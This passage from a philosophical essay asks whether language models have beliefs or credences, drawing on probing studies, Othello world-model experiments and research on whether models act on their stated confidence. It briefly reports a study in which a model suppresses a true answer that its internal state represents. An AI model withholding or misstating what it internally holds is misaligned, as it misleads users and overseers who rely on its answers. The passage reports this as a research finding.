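One possible source of a standard of accuracy is the practice in which people use the outputs. If an assistant tells a patient that it is 95 per cent sure a drug is safe, and a large share of such claims turn out to be wrong, she can fairly complain that the number was misleading. But passengers can also complain about a wrong bus timetable. The timetable is subject to a standard of accuracy, which the bus company has a duty to meet, but that standard doesn't make the timetable's contents credences.

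Alternatively, the network itself may apply the standard, by revising its confidence in response to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were highly confident and accurate when given true evidence about a question, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence also lowered their confidence, whereas conditionalization would leave it unchanged. A defender of the constitutive reading can answer that people violate norms too, and that a credence remains subject to the norms it violates. That is fair, but it makes the norm harder to detect, because neither obeying it nor violating it would then show that it applies.

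Hofweber and colleagues offer the most developed constitutive account of language models. They hold that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, and they distinguish an irrational person, who falls short of the norms of rationality, from a toaster, to which the norms don't apply. In their view, a model that has only been pretrained is like the toaster. Training that rewards truthful answers can make the norm of truth apply to the model's states, which may then become beliefs.

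However, they determine which standard a state is subject to by looking at what training selected it to do. This appeal to function identifies the beliefs, and the constitutive reading then adds that a norm applies to them. Their formula for credences doesn't identify beliefs either, because it also produces a number for a pretrained model, and they deny that such a model generally has beliefs. So the constitutive reading might correctly describe a network's credences without helping anyone find them.

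Their application of Joyce's theorem also has a gap. They argue that a model trained for truthfulness aims at truth, so it should have a low Brier score, and its credences should therefore obey the probability axioms. But rewarding only correct answers amounts to measuring inaccuracy by plain distance from the truth, and the theorem doesn't hold for that measure. A network trained with a Brier penalty on its stated confidence comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, although the penalty usually applies to one answer at a time and not to a claim and its negation together.

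Contradictions in training text also make it harder to judge whether a model obeys these norms. Hofweber and colleagues note that people learn from a world without contradictions, while models learn from text full of them. If a model trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be failing to meet the norm of coherence or reproducing its training text. They propose to separate these explanations by training models from scratch on text whose incoherence researchers can control.

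### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal state would have to do for it to be useful to call it a belief, rather than starting from a norm. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about settled matters that the training text covers; if it represents credences, it has a low penalty on a strictly proper measure |
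| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic or the probability axioms, extends to combinations of claims and survives rephrasing |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects |
| Use | The network relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output |

The accuracy condition is meant to help explain the network's success, not to serve as a norm. For example, true beliefs about geography would explain why a model answers questions about capital cities correctly. A network trained entirely on falsehoods might fail the condition, even though a person deceived by a demon about everything still has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that asking for reasonable opinions instead of true ones might be better philosophy. They prefer accuracy because researchers can test for it, so their conditions are best read as a guide to finding beliefs, not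 a definition of belief.

Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small separate programs that predict from a network's activations whether a claim is true. In an earlier paper, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on simple factual sentences. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on the original kind of sentence. When the test included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

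Coherence doesn't rule out such alternatives to truth, since being true according to most Westerners could be as coherent as being true. Researchers can't easily separate the two by testing for accuracy either, because they need claims whose answers everyone agrees on. The Great Wall problem therefore arises inside the network too, since a state that tracks accepted opinion would look just like one that tracks truth wherever opinion is right.

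The evidence on uniformity is discouraging, at least for simple methods. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact. They fail when judging a statement requires computing and storing intermediate results, and they depend on which layer researchers examine and on whether they tell the model to judge correctness. Herrmann and Levinstein tie uniformity to the methods available, so they would not treat this result as final, since a better method might find one system where current probes find several.

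The clearest evidence that a network uses its internal representation of a "world" comes from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. That alone might show only that the probes had learned to reconstruct the board from the moves, so the researchers also edited the activations to represent a different board. The network changed its predicted moves to suit the edited position, which showed that it was using the board state the probes had found.

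Truth states have not always passed this kind of test. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished true premises from false ones in the model Minerva-7B with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the direction the probe relied on restored the true answer in none of the 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, while removing a direction associated with the false answer restored it in 11. This shows that information can be present in a network without controlling a particular answer. It doesn't show that the network never uses the information, because removing a truth signal would not be expected to make a network more truthful, even if the network used that signal.

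### Do models act on their confidence?

People avoid bets and ask for help when they are unsure. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether language models do something similar. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted for overconfidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option of not answering.

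The model got 64 per cent of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could choose a fifth option to decline, it declined 57 per cent of them and got 69 per cent of the rest right. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of declining than the general difficulty of the question. At a confidence of about 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or decline, and each additional 10 percentage points of confidence made declining about 12 points less likely. However, confidence left most of the variation in the model's choices unexplained.

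To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its activations on questions where it strongly favoured one of the answers over declining and on questions where it favoured an answer only slightly. The model declined 66.5 per cent of new questions when they subtracted this difference from its activations, and 7 per cent when they added it. They estimate that 67 per cent of the effect came through a shift of confidence from declining to the possible answers.

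That estimate is weaker evidence than it seems. The model always picked the option with the highest probability, so moving probability away from declining is nearly the same as declining less. The altered activations might represent confidence in the answer, or just a tendency to answer. The experiment with GPT-4o avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before declining was an option.

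They also found that confidence stated in words helped predict when models would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Both measures seem to reflect parts of a richer internal state. If so, neither number is simply the model's credence, and either may differ in accuracy from whatever guides the model's choice to answer or decline.

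Other evidence is less favourable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence expressed in words with internal measures of confidence across 30 models and 10 tasks, and found only weak agreement on individual questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but failed to use it, behaving as if mistakes hardly mattered even when a wrong answer carried a severe penalty. If a person said she was only 60 per cent sure and then bet her house at even odds, we would doubt either her sincerity or her judgement.

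A later experiment suggests that the answer depends on how capable the model is. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how likely the claim was and 13 to ask for a decision that depended on it. They then tested whether a single number for each case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others.

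For the most capable models, the number usually predicted which of two cases would get the higher probability or the more favourable decision. It was right about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. A single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Predictions were much less reliable for weaker models.

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. A person should accept a bet that wins two points if a claim is true and loses one if it is false whenever the claim is more than one third likely. The same threshold applies to acting on a claim when missing a true case would be twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept the bet than to act on an equivalent instruction, while the strongest models were nearly consistent. This may explain some of the disagreement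 with the earlier studies, although the tasks were also different.

Even in a capable model, the probability it gives need not belong to the network as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. The weights did not change, so if these numbers are credences, they belong at least partly to a particular conversation.

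These results support attributing credences to models in the sense that Glüer and Wikforss's account of belief would allow, as states defined by their role in producing behaviour. They don't support the claim that those credences aim at accuracy, because a model could consistently report and act on a number that was badly wrong. Consistency by itself also doesn't show that the number is a credence. One number would perfectly predict all the outputs of a short hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of kidney disease by regression, prints the result and recommends a test whenever the risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

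Anyone who thinks acting consistently on a number is enough for a credence has to accept that this program has one, or explain what else is needed. The most plausible further requirement is range, which the program lacks. It can't use its estimate to answer a new kind of question, and it has no estimates about unrelated subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions of coherence and uniformity require this kind of range. Smolin and Wilder tested part of it by predicting networks' decisions in an area they had left out when fitting their statistical model, and their predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest networks.
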